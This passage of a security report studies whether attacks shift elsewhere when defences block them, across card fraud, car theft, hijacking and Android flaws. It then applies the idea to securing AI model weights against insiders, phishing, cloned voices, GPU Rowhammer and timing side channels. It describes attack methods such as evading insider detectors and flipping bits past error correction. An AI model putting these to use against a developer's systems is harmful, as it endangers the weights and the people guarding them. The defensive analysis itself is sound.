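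Much of the rise in remote purchase fraud between 2004 and 2008 would probably have happened without chip cards, because the growth of online shopping gave thieves so much more to steal. The fraud more than doubled in those years, and people often cite this as a textbook case of displacement. But according to APACS, the value of online shopping rose from £3.5 billion in 2000 to £41.2 billion in 2008, almost twelvefold, while remote purchase fraud grew about four and a half times.

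UK Finance reports that card fraud fell from 8.4p per £100 of spending in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. Remote purchases made up about 70% of the losses in both years, so remote purchase fraud fell from about 5.9p to 4.1p per £100 of all card spending. Online spending has probably grown faster than total card spending, so remote purchase fraud should have fallen even more per £100 spent online.

None of this shows how many counterfeiters switched to remote purchases, because no comparable country without chips could serve as a control. The move to foreign cash machines is better evidence of displacement, since it involved the same stolen data and had little to do with online shopping.

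Banks later made remote purchase fraud harder too, by sending customers one-time passcodes to confirm payments. Criminals responded by tricking people into revealing the codes. The average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses hardly changed. A lower *r*, the harm of a redirected attack, does not help much if attackers can make up for it by attacking more often.

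Something similar may have happened with bank transfers. Banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the account, which makes it harder to divert a payment meant for someone else. Diverted payments made up over half of the losses from tricked customers in 2020 but less than a quarter in 2025. Losses from scams in which the victim means to pay the criminal, for example for a fake investment, grew by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Total losses from tricked customers were about £156 million higher in 2025 than in 2020, so displacement is unlikely to be the only cause. UK Finance has an interest in pointing to scams that start online, because it wants technology companies to share the cost.

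### Immobilisers and older cars

Britain required steering locks only on new cars, so thieves could switch to older ones. West Germany required much the same lock on every car, old and new, in the early 1960s, which left thieves no unprotected cars to steal. Barry Webb's 1994 comparison of three countries found a large and lasting fall in car theft in West Germany.

The electronic immobiliser is a better-studied example. It blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the right key is in the ignition. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, measured the effect on 24 car models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008. Manufacturers had made the device standard in different years, depending on the model, which allowed a comparison between cars with and without it that were otherwise similar. In simplified form,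 their equation is

ln(theft rate) = *β* × (share of cars with an immobiliser) + adjustments for calendar year, model, age and year of manufacture

An earlier version of the study estimated *β* at −0.72 and treated this as a 72% lower risk of theft for cars with an engine immobiliser. It also found that the risk for older cars without the device rose by 26% once protected cars of the same model were on the road. This left a net reduction of 46%, so by this estimate displacement cancelled roughly a third of the gain. The final version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the net reduction at 40%.

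The 2013 percentages overstate the reductions and understate the increase because they are coefficients from a logarithmic equation, read directly as percentages. A coefficient of −0.72 multiplies the theft rate by *e*^−0.72, or about 0.49, so the risk fell by 51%, not 72%. With the same correction, the net reduction is 37% instead of 46%, and the increase for older cars is 30% instead of 26%. The estimate for older cars is imprecise enough that chance could explain it. The figure of "a third" compares theft rates rather than numbers of thefts. When most cars on the road were still old, a larger share of the thefts may have moved to them, and this share would have shrunk as owners scrapped those cars.

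Some thieves instead stole keys from homes, car showrooms and jackets in restaurants, or took the car away on a truck. Van Ours and Vollaard cite anecdotal evidence that only a minority did this, which fits the finding that the device remained about as effective for ten years. Motorcycle theft also kept falling, so thieves do not seem to have switched to motorcycles in large numbers.

The protection was weakest for the most valuable cars. It was about twice as large for the two cheapest classes as for the others, and for executive cars, such as the Mercedes E-class, the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. They think this is probably because joyriders take cheap cars off the street and give up easily, while professionals steal expensive cars to order or for parts. An AI developer's model weights are much more like the expensive cars than the cheap ones, so the average reduction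 of 40% is probably too optimistic for model weights.

About ten years after the immobiliser became standard, professional thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the original key. More recently, thieves have used radio equipment to relay the signal from a keyless fob inside the owner's house to the car outside. Software may get less than the decade of protection that immobilisers gave car owners, because AI can help attackers search for a way around a new defence.

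### Metal detectors and terrorism

In 1972, hijackers seized 31 US aircraft. In January 1973, US airports began searching all passengers and their hand luggage, and Time magazine reported that nobody hijacked a domestic airliner in the first five months. Screening may not have been the only cause. The authorities had been catching a growing share of hijackers, from 15% in 1968 to 60% in 1972, and in February 1973 the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, agreed to punish or return them.

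Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, asked whether terrorists had switched to other types of attack. They treated a terrorist group as a kind of business with limited money and people. If one method starts to require more of these, the group should make more use of methods that now require less by comparison. To test this, they counted international terrorist attacks of each type in every quarter from 1968 to 1988.

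The study uses vector autoregression, which predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of all types. The equations also include a variable that is 0 before airports installed metal detectors and 1 afterwards. If there were more kidnappings after 1973 than the recent numbers would predict, the variable's coefficient measures the difference.

Hijackings fell after 1973, while kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges in buildings rose. In *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama article about Enders's work, Bocchino describes a one-for-one shift that left the total number of incidents unchanged. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, summarises a 2006 review that combined five studies and reached a similar result. Airport security led to about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 7 more attacks of other kinds, and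 the overall change was not statistically significant. But the five studies are far from independent, since four use data from the same two decades and several share authors.

Counting incidents may even understate the damage. Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, report an estimate for attacks that killed at least one person. Leaving out the terms for other events, it is

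*y*ₜ = 4.04 + 0.41 *y*ₜ₋₁ + 5.62 *M*

Here *y*ₜ is the number of fatal attacks in a quarter, *y*ₜ₋₁ is the number in the previous quarter, and *M* is 1 once the metal detectors are in place. The immediate effect is 5.62 more fatal attacks per quarter. Because each quarter's attacks also raise the next quarter's, the long-run effect is 5.62 ÷ (1 − 0.406), or about 9.5 more per quarter. If that is right, *r* was above 1, because the attacks that replaced hijackings killed people more often.

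Enders and Sandler show in the same paper that this estimate is fragile. When they added three and a half years of newer data, the immediate effect fell to 4.71 and was no longer significant at the 5% level. Another model, which left out metal detectors and only allowed for periods of high and low terrorism, fitted the data better.

Among other general problems with the method, they note that the 1973 variable picks up anything else that changed at about the same time, and there is no equivalent of a control area. Palestinian groups and left-wing groups in Europe, for example, were very active in the mid-1970s for reasons unrelated to airports. The fall in hijackings is much more certain, because it was so large and lasted so long.

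If the totals are right, they suggest that politically motivated attackers as a whole can keep up their activity when one method becomes much harder. Kidnapping was a good substitute for many of these groups because, like hijacking, it yields hostages, publicity and leverage. The totals cannot show whether would-be hijackers became kidnappers. The data combine many groups with different aims and do not identify which attacks had state backing.

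Enders and Sandler found that after the United States fortified its embassies, there were fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run, because attackers waited for staff to leave the grounds. However, their later analysis found that fatal attacks worldwide fell by about five per quarter after the 1985 fortification, and the result held in newer data. Embassy security may therefore have reduced deaths overall, even though some attackers switched to a deadlier method.

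Drawing on this work, Enders told Bocchino that defensive measures do little against terrorism, because terrorists look for the weakest link, and that governments do better to go after terrorists' money, weapons and recruits. That advice is hard for a company to follow against a foreign intelligence agency. It also seems too pessimistic about defence, given the embassy result and the experience with cars.

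Hijackers eventually returned to aircraft. The men who seized four planes on 11 September 2001 went through security under rules that allowed short knives on board. The checks mostly met the rules, but the rules, like a flawed specification, did not cover this kind of attack.

### Android and the flaws attackers used elsewhere

Memory-safety flaws, such as buffer overflows, let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. They are among the most useful bugs to attackers because they can let attackers run their own code. Languages such as Rust and Kotlin prevent most of these flaws automatically. This protection is similar to the property Claude proved for 123 open-source libraries, so Android offers an early look at what may happen when such flaws become rare.

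Around 2019, Google began writing more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages. By its count, memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 35% over the same period, then to 24% in 2024 and below 20% in 2025. Google got most of this benefit without rewriting the old code, because bugs are concentrated in new code and engineers gradually find and fix the old ones.

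The same figures imply that the number of other flaws rose from about 70 in 2019 to nearly 160 in 2022. The 2019 number follows from 223 flaws being 76% of the total. People who look for bugs may have turned to the kinds that were left, which would be harmless displacement when they report what they find. Android also grew in that time, which may explain some of the rise. These are counts of discovered flaws, not of attacks.

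The best public figures on attacks are Google's annual counts of zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the product's maker has released a fix. Google counted 98 for 2023 (revised from 97), 75 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. Over those years, the share in business products, rather than phones, browsers and home computers, rose from 37% to 44% and then to 48%. In 2024, 20 of the 33 business zero-days were in security and networking products, such as the gateways that employees use to connect to a company's network from home.

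Attackers seem to be moving from browsers to less protected targets. Zero-days in browsers fell from 17 in 2023 to 11 in 2024, and in 2025 they made up less than a tenth of the zero-day total. Browser makers have spent years isolating web pages from the rest of the computer, while many network gateways still run old C code with few such defences.

Phones fit the pattern less well. Their count fell from 17 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025. Attacks on phones often need several flaws in a row, so better defences can raise the count while making each attack harder. The counts also include only discovered attacks, and researchers have been paying more attention to business products.

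The buyers of these attacks also differ in what they need to break into. A government that wants to read a journalist's messages needs to get into the journalist's phone, and a flaw in a company's gateway won't help. A group that wants to get into a company's network can use either a browser flaw or a gateway flaw. The zero-day counts can't show how many of these groups switched from browsers to gateways, but they do show that overall exploitation hasn't declined much while phones and browsers became harder to attack. The counts end in 2025, and AI has since become much better at finding flaws, so the 2026 figures could be very different.

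### Why some attacks moved more than others

| Measure | Effect on the blocked attack | Where attacks increased | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cards | Counterfeit losses down 97%, 2008 to 2025 | Foreign machines without chips at first; probably some remote purchases | Total losses about the same, but lower relative to spending since 2016 |
| Immobilisers | Theft risk of protected cars down by half or more | Older cars; some theft of keys | About 40% less theft |
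| Metal detectors | About 6 fewer hijackings per period | Kidnappings, sieges and assassinations | No clear change in the number of attacks; possibly more deaths |
| Safer languages in Android | Memory-safety flaws down 62%, 2019 to 2022 | Possibly network gateways and other business products | Unknown |

Displacement seems to have been larger when the alternative served the same goal, needed similar skills and had little protection. The foreign cash machines met all three conditions, because a counterfeiter could use the same stolen data and equipment to get the same cash without facing a chip reader. Kidnapping also met them reasonably well. It gave terrorists hostages and used the same weapons and people as a hijacking, and nobody could guard every diplomat and business traveller.

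Older cars were unprotected and easy to steal for anyone who could hot-wire them, but they suited only some thieves. A joyrider could use one, but a professional with a buyer for a nearly new car could not deliver a ten-year-old one. The professional could steal the newer car's key instead, but that often meant breaking into a house, which takes different skills and carries more risk. These limits may be why so much car theft disappeared.

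Four cases are too few to prove such a rule, and researchers have studied them partly because the effects were very visible. But the conditions agree with the rational-choice account, since each makes the alternative more rewarding, more likely to succeed or easier to try. They also fit what happened with steering locks in Britain, where some cars still had none, and in West Germany, where every car had one.

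When an AI developer verifies only part of its software, the unverified part meets all three conditions. Bribing an engineer would serve the same goal, but most hackers lack the skills for it.

The developer can do little about an attacker's goals or skills, but it can decide which alternatives to leave unprotected. Verifying one component after another, starting with the easiest, would repeat the British approach to steering locks. It would probably be better to harden every component along one route to the weights, such as remote access from the internet, including the old protocols kept for compatibility. If a neighbouring component can't be verified yet, a safer language or stricter isolation would still make it a less attractive alternative for attackers.

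## Insiders and the deception of staff

Even if a developer hardens every component between the internet and the weights, some people must still be able to use them. An access-control program decides whose requests to grant. It checks whether a request carries a valid credential, such as a password or a cryptographic key, and whether the policy gives the credential's owner the necessary permission. In simplified form, engineers might prove that

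the server releases file *f* in response to request *q* only if *q* carries a valid credential of some user *u*, and the policy lets *u* read *f*

The theorem links the request to a credential, and the credential to a name on a list. It doesn't cover who sent the request or why, because the program receives only data. An honest engineer, an engineer who has taken a bribe, and a stranger with an engineer's password all send the same data, so a correct program grants all three requests.

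An attacker can obtain someone's permission in several ways:

- A malicious insider has legitimate access and chooses to misuse it, for instance for money or to impress a new employer.
- A coerced insider misuses access under pressure, perhaps because a government has threatened relatives.
- A planted employee takes the job in order to misuse it, often under a false name.
- A deceived employee means no harm but reveals a password, approves a request or opens a file for an attacker. This person isn't an insider in the sense used here.

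These cases need different defences. A safer login procedure protects a deceived employee but doesn't stop a malicious insider, who logs in properly. Good pay may make bribery harder but won't deter someone sent by a government.

Formally verified access control still limits each employee to the permissions in the policy, so its protection against insiders depends on how strict that policy is. If the policy allows a thousand engineers to copy the weights, even a perfect access-control program will let any of them do it.

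### Secrets taken from AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole confidential information. Prosecutors said it described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Ding uploaded over 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded them to a personal computer that December, less than two weeks before resigning.

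The Justice Department announced the indictment in March 2024. It alleges that Ding avoided detection by pasting text from Google's files into a note-taking program on a company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those, a method that required no software flaw.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended the theft to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. The trade-secret convictions stood, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

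The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, the uploads went on for almost a year, which is a concern for developers because a careful thief with professional help could presumably have done better.

Theft is harder to distinguish from an ordinary job change when staff move between rival developers. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that Li had copied confidential files to a personal system around the time of accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI. A judge dismissed that suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026).

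Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. The ruling concerned OpenAI's role, so it doesn't settle what Li took. The copying xAI alleged would not have required a software flaw either.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television's USB port. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the criminal complaint against one of the company's engineers. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded the engineer near the room about six times that month, although the engineer was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI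 says it filmed the engineer checking behind the television.

The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. The complaint does not explain what the recordings were for. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal, the engineer pleaded not guilty in November to the only charge, intercepting oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

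Prosecutors also allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting the engineer for a job on an AI project in Saudi Arabia (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026). A job offer is not evidence of spying. On 24 November, a judge allowed the engineer's release on a $1 million bond (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bugging Case*, 2026). The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. The trial will start on 20 January (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

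Whatever the jury decides, no proof about a server protects against a recorder in a meeting room. The complaint says the engineer also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars, which is an intended use of such a tool.

### Recruiting people who already have access

An earlier case shows that a government can recruit staff at a technology company. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes charges against two employees accused of giving Saudi officials private information about Twitter users. The users included critics of the Saudi government, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. In August 2022, a jury convicted one of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. The other had left the country.

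According to prosecutors, neither employee's job required looking up this information, but Twitter's internal tools allowed it. A stricter policy would therefore have helped, and verified software could have enforced it.

Criminals who want money recruit staff too. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support workers to copy customer data. The criminals then demanded $20 million to keep quiet, which Coinbase refused to pay. The bribed workers used access they already had. Ransom gangs may therefore be more willing to approach staff than we would expect given that hacking and bribery take different skills, at least when the staff are poorly paid contractors who can see valuable data.

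These cases belong mainly to the part of the risk that verification never addressed, 1 − *s* in the formula for residual risk. They can't show how large that part is, because the public hears mostly about people who get caught. None of them is good evidence of displacement either, because nobody has shown that the people involved tried to exploit software first and failed.

The reported losses or allegations at Google, xAI and OpenAI concern documents and conversations, and no theft of weights has been reported. That may be because know-how is easier to take. Know-how is also valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The specialists they consulted rated recruitment of staff and similar threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs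 to leading states. This rating is a judgement, not a measured success rate.

### Employees hired under false identities

North Korea sends out IT workers who get remote jobs abroad under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn money for the government. The employer mails a laptop to what appears to be the worker's home address in the United States. An accomplice there keeps it switched on in a "laptop farm" and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees an approved laptop connecting from an American address.

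In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms. Prosecutors said one group had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies. At a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, someone working with the group allegedly opened files containing export-controlled technical data. A month later, a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 companies.

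The security-training company KnowBe4 hired one of these workers in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing because the worker was using a real American's identity. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new laptop started loading malicious software, and it reported that the worker had not accessed its data.

Few people had the skills to hold a technical job under a false identity, but AI removes much of that limit. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the job. Some apparently could not write code or communicate professionally in English without it.

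These schemes don't need a flaw in the employer's software. But most of the workers seem to want wages, and a remote contractor is unlikely to have access to a leading model's weights. A state that wanted the weights would have to get someone onto a much smaller team, where colleagues meet in person. Recruiting someone already on that team might be easier.

### Passwords, help desks and cloned voices

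In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores data for other businesses. The security firm Mandiant identified about 165 customers whose data might have been exposed. It traced every intrusion it handled to stolen customer passwords, and the affected accounts did not require a second login step. The attackers did not break into Snowflake's own software, so proving that software correct would not have stopped the thefts.

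An attacker can get a password by asking staff for one. Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, said that hackers got into its systems in April 2025 through impersonation that involved a third party. The company estimated the cost at about £300 million. In July 2025 the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, over an attack two years earlier. Clorox alleges that a caller asked for new passwords and received them without proving their identity. Cognizant denies that it was responsible for Clorox's security.

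A help desk must be able to let people back in when they lose a password or phone. If it gives an impostor a new password, the access-control program will accept it because the password is genuine. Attackers use similar tricks on volunteers who maintain open-source packages.

Recognising a colleague's voice is no longer a reliable check. In a 2025 study, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played people recordings of real voices and AI copies. Listeners judged a copy to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time. They correctly recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

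Video can be just as convincing. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the firm's finance chief and several colleagues. They were AI-generated fakes, and the scammers got the employee to transfer about $25 million without having to break into Arup's systems.

Written messages have been measured more directly. 

In late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. An AI system researched each person online and wrote a tailored message. About 54% of the recipients clicked the link, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate for generic phishing emails was 12%. In a 2025 test that Heiding ran with journalists, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on AI-written emails that were not tailored to them.

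Not everyone who clicked a link would have gone on to reveal a password. But an attacker can write to many people. If each has a 54% chance of clicking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five people clicks is 1 − 0.46⁵, or 98%. AI systems have also improved a great deal since these tests, so their tailored messages are probably more convincing now.

Training staff to recognize phishing helps only a little. In a study published in 2025, more than 19,500 employees of a California hospital system received simulated phishing messages over eight months. Training reduced the share who fell for a message by less than two percentage points. A developer should therefore assume that some of its staff will be deceived, and make sure that one mistake isn't enough to expose the model weights.

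### How many people need access?

Suppose an attacker could recruit any given employee with a probability of 0.001, and employees are independent of one another. If *m* people have access, the chance that at least one of them is recruitable is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*m*

For 50 people this is about 5%, and for 1,000 people about 63%. The probability of 0.001 is invented, but for other small values too, a risk that is negligible for one person can become large for a big organisation.

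If the system releases the weights only when two people approve, the attacker needs two recruitable people. The last column of the table gives the chance that there are at least two, which is 1 minus the combined chance of having none or exactly one.

| People with access | At least one recruitable | At least two recruitable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

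Two-person approval reduces the risk about fortyfold in a group of 50, but only by a little more than half in a group of 1,000. It therefore works best when few people can approve. The actual gain is smaller than in the table because employees' choices are not independent. Layoffs or an unpopular decision could make many of them resentful at once, and someone who has agreed to help may know which colleague would join in.

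The calculation also overstates the danger in one respect. A recruitable employee is useful only if the attacker finds them before someone raises the alarm. If each employee has a 5% chance of reporting an approach, the chance that nobody reports anything after 20 approaches is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A competent intelligence agency would avoid approaching 20 people by first looking for someone with debts, a grievance or relatives it can threaten, and spending months getting to know them.

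States invest in recruiting insiders. The Justice Department has charged two Chinese nationals with trying to recruit US service members, and the FBI says the operation paid sources through hidden cash drops.

### One insider among 2,000 staff

Developers can also watch for unusual behaviour, such as someone opening files unrelated to their work. Suppose one insider works among 2,000 staff. A detector flags insiders 90% of the time and honest employees 1% of the time. The chance that a flagged person is the insider is

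(0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.9 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,999) ≈ 0.04

The detector flags about 21 people on average, and about 20 of them are innocent. So only about 4% of the flags are right, even though the detector seems accurate.

Checking 21 people is feasible if each flag leads only to a quiet look at their access logs, but it would be unacceptable if each led to an interrogation or suspension. A company that ran the detector every month could wrongly flag employees about 240 times a year. Most companies may have no insider to find in most months, and then every flag is wrong.

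Restricting access also makes the same detector much more useful, even if its accuracy doesn't improve. If only 50 people can reach the weights and one of them is the insider, monitoring them produces about 0.5 false flags and 0.9 true ones, so about 65% of the flags are right.

An insider who knows how the detector works can stay below its threshold. Ding's alleged copying of text into notes would be one way to try. The assumed 90% is therefore probably too high for a patient spy, whose behaviour may look normal until the day of the theft.

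### What verified software can enforce

| Defence | What verified software can enforce | What depends on people | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Nobody outside the list can read the weights | Who goes on the list | Slower research; more requests for help |
| Two-person approval | Two different credentials must approve the same request | Whether both people read it and act independently | Delays, especially at night and in emergencies |
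| Limits on copying | No user can export more than a set amount | Who can change the limit | Slower backups and transfers |
| Vetting | Only people marked as vetted get access | The vetting itself | Months of waiting; loss of privacy; lost recruits |
| Phishing-resistant login | A login works only with a key tied to the real site | How staff replace a lost key | Devices to buy and replace |

The specification can also remove the permission to copy the weights altogether. Engineers could try to prove that nobody can copy them, rather than that only authorised people can. Researchers would send experiments to a server that runs them and returns limited results. This would protect against a bribed researcher as well as a deceived one, because neither would have permission to copy the weights. Administrators who can change the server's software or policy would still be a danger, but there could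 be far fewer of them than researchers.

Because model weights are so large, limiting how fast data can leave a server slows an insider who tries to copy them, even if nobody knows who the insider is. If a model takes up two terabytes and the server lets out no more than one gigabyte a day, copying the whole model takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, and that it required two people to authorise access to the weights.

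But such limits burden research. Some experiments require direct access to a model's internal numbers, and moving a model to another data centre means copying all of it. Developers will need exceptions, and an insider will try to qualify for one. Two-person approval can also become a formality when colleagues trust each other and approve dozens of requests a day. Software can check that two people approved a request, but not that the second person read it.

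Phishing-resistant login is less of a burden on staff. An employee's security key or phone holds a separate secret key for each website. At login, the site sends a random number, and the device signs it along with the site's address. A fake site has a different address, so it can't obtain a signature that the real site would accept. The secret key never leaves the device, so an employee can't read it out to a criminal over the phone, as British bank customers can with a one-time passcode.

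Google began requiring security keys for its more than 85,000 employees in early 2017, and in 2018 it said it had not confirmed any takeovers of work accounts since then. This is the company's own count, but it is much better than the result of training at the hospital system. Attackers can still take over a laptop after its owner has logged in, or persuade a help desk to register a new key. Requiring staff to replace lost keys in person would prevent the second attack, though it would be inconvenient for anyone who works remotely.

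### Vetting and the freedom to do research

Vetting is the main defence against planted employees, and software can do little to replace it. A private company can check documents in person, speak to former employers and look for debts or undisclosed ties to a government, but it can't see intelligence files. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests giving AI developers more access to the US government's vetting programmes. Gekker and colleagues also include vetting among their priorities, though not in their top ten.

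Many AI researchers come from abroad, and strict vetting could delay or exclude them. Using nationality as a warning sign would be unfair and inaccurate, because nearly everyone it flagged would be innocent. But a government can more easily threaten an employee whose family lives within its reach. Helping employees report such pressure without risking their jobs might do more good than treating them as suspects.

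The most restrictive measures are meant to protect know-how from the most capable states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, where each person knows only the part of a project that their work requires. An employee recruited by a foreign state then has less to reveal, but researchers can't help with problems they aren't allowed to know about.

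A developer doesn't have to apply the same restrictions to everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at Level 4 but its know-how only at Level 2, because it considers the weights the likelier target. Most researchers would be free to talk to each other, while a small group would control the weights. The company would have to accept that some of its methods will leak, including through employees who leave for a competitor without breaking any rules.

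## Hardware and physical access

Verified access control can stop a data-centre technician from reading the model weights through the server's software, but the technician can still physically open the server. Proofs about software assume an idealised machine, so they remain valid even if an attacker changes or observes the real one.

Suppose a kernel keeps one bit for each program, set to 1 if the program may read the weights and 0 if it may not. Engineers prove that no request from the network program can change its bit from 0 to 1. If an electrical disturbance in the memory chip changes the bit, the kernel will still follow its specification and let the program read the weights.

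Attackers can cause such disturbances, or observe physical traces of a computation, just by running a program on the same machine, but attaching a device to it requires someone in the building.

### Flipped bits in GPU memory

A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that neighbouring rows lose charge faster, and some of their bits flip before the next refresh. The program only needs permission to use its own memory.

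Rowhammer had been known for about a decade before anyone showed that it works on the memory of discrete graphics cards. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports 8 bit flips on NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation GPU, and none on two other GPUs. A few flips in the right place made an AI model much less accurate.

In April 2026, researchers published two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that used bit flips in GPU memory to take over the whole computer. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that both work only if the IOMMU, the hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach, is off, which is the default. A third attack, published the same week, works even with the IOMMU on. This matters for the seL4 proofs because they assume that devices with direct memory access do not misbehave.

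NVIDIA's main recommendation was to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits alongside the data. On these GPUs, it can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. If three flip, it may "correct" the wrong bit and pass on false data. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that defeats this protection. The attack causes up to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack.

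A simple estimate shows why the number of flips matters so much. If *n* flips fall at random on *w* blocks of memory, then

blocks with two flips ≈ *n*² ÷ 2*w*

Error correction had worked against earlier attacks only because flips were rare. The best of those attacks caused about 95 flips in a memory bank of 8.4 million blocks, so an attacker would need about 1,900 banks to expect one double flip. Lin and colleagues caused about 23,600 flips in each bank of 4.2 million blocks on the A5000, the most vulnerable GPU they tested. The formula predicts about 265 double flips in the four banks they tested, and they found 306, plus two triple flips.

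With error correction on, the researchers went from ordinary user access to full control of a computer with an A6000 GPU. The preparation took four days and the final stage under two minutes. About once an hour, the attack also caused an uncorrectable error that disabled the GPU until someone reset it. Recovery can take up to 20 minutes on cloud systems.

The immediate danger to the weights of leading models seems limited. The attacker must run their own program on the GPU, which a customer who only sends text to a model can't do. Most of the accelerators that train and run these models also use HBM, a different type of memory from the A6000's. Lin and colleagues caused no bit flips on the HBM GPUs they tested, or on newer GPUs with the same type of memory as the A6000. But the A6000 looked fairly safe in July 2025, when researchers could flip only 8 bits, so a failed attempt on HBM is weak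 evidence that HBM is safe.

### Timing and the state a kernel cannot clear

A side channel is a physical trace of computation, such as timing or power use, that reveals secrets. The seL4 confidentiality proof leaves out timing. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* explains why the kernel's developers could not simply add it.

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than main memory. It also stores recent address translations and predictions about which instructions will come next. When the kernel switches from program A to program B, traces of A's activity remain in all of these. B then runs slightly faster or slower depending on what A did, so B can learn something about A's secrets by timing itself. A could also deliberately send B a secret this way, even if the two programs share no memory.

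To prevent this, the system must either divide each piece of shared state between A and B or have the kernel clear it at every switch. After clearing it, the kernel must also wait until a fixed time before starting B, because how long the clearing takes may depend on what A did.

The kernel can divide the larger caches by giving A and B suitable regions of physical memory. The smaller caches and stored predictions inside each processor core are too small to divide this way, so the kernel has to clear them. But when Qian Ge tested x86 and Arm processors for a 2019 thesis, all of them lacked instructions for clearing many of these parts, and some parts could not be turned off either. On such a processor, no kernel can close every timing channel, however good its code and proofs are.

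Filling a cache with harmless data is a possible workaround. To prove that this pushes out every trace of A, engineers would need to know exactly how the processor chooses which data to replace, and manufacturers are unlikely to tell them. Sison considers such a proof infeasible without that information.

Sison's group and ETH Zürich have therefore worked on a RISC-V processor with the missing features. One instruction clears all the state inside a core and waits until a set time. Software can also divide the last cache before main memory into parts of different sizes and clear each part separately. The proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on such hardware is still under way. The proof will not help an AI developer whose servers use x86 or Arm processors until the manufacturers of those processors add similar features.

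Side channels are usually too slow to steal a model's weights, but they can be fast enough to steal the encryption key, which is all an attacker needs if they already have an encrypted copy of the weights. At a hypothetical rate of 1,000 bytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 63 years, while a 32-byte key would take about a thirtieth of a second.

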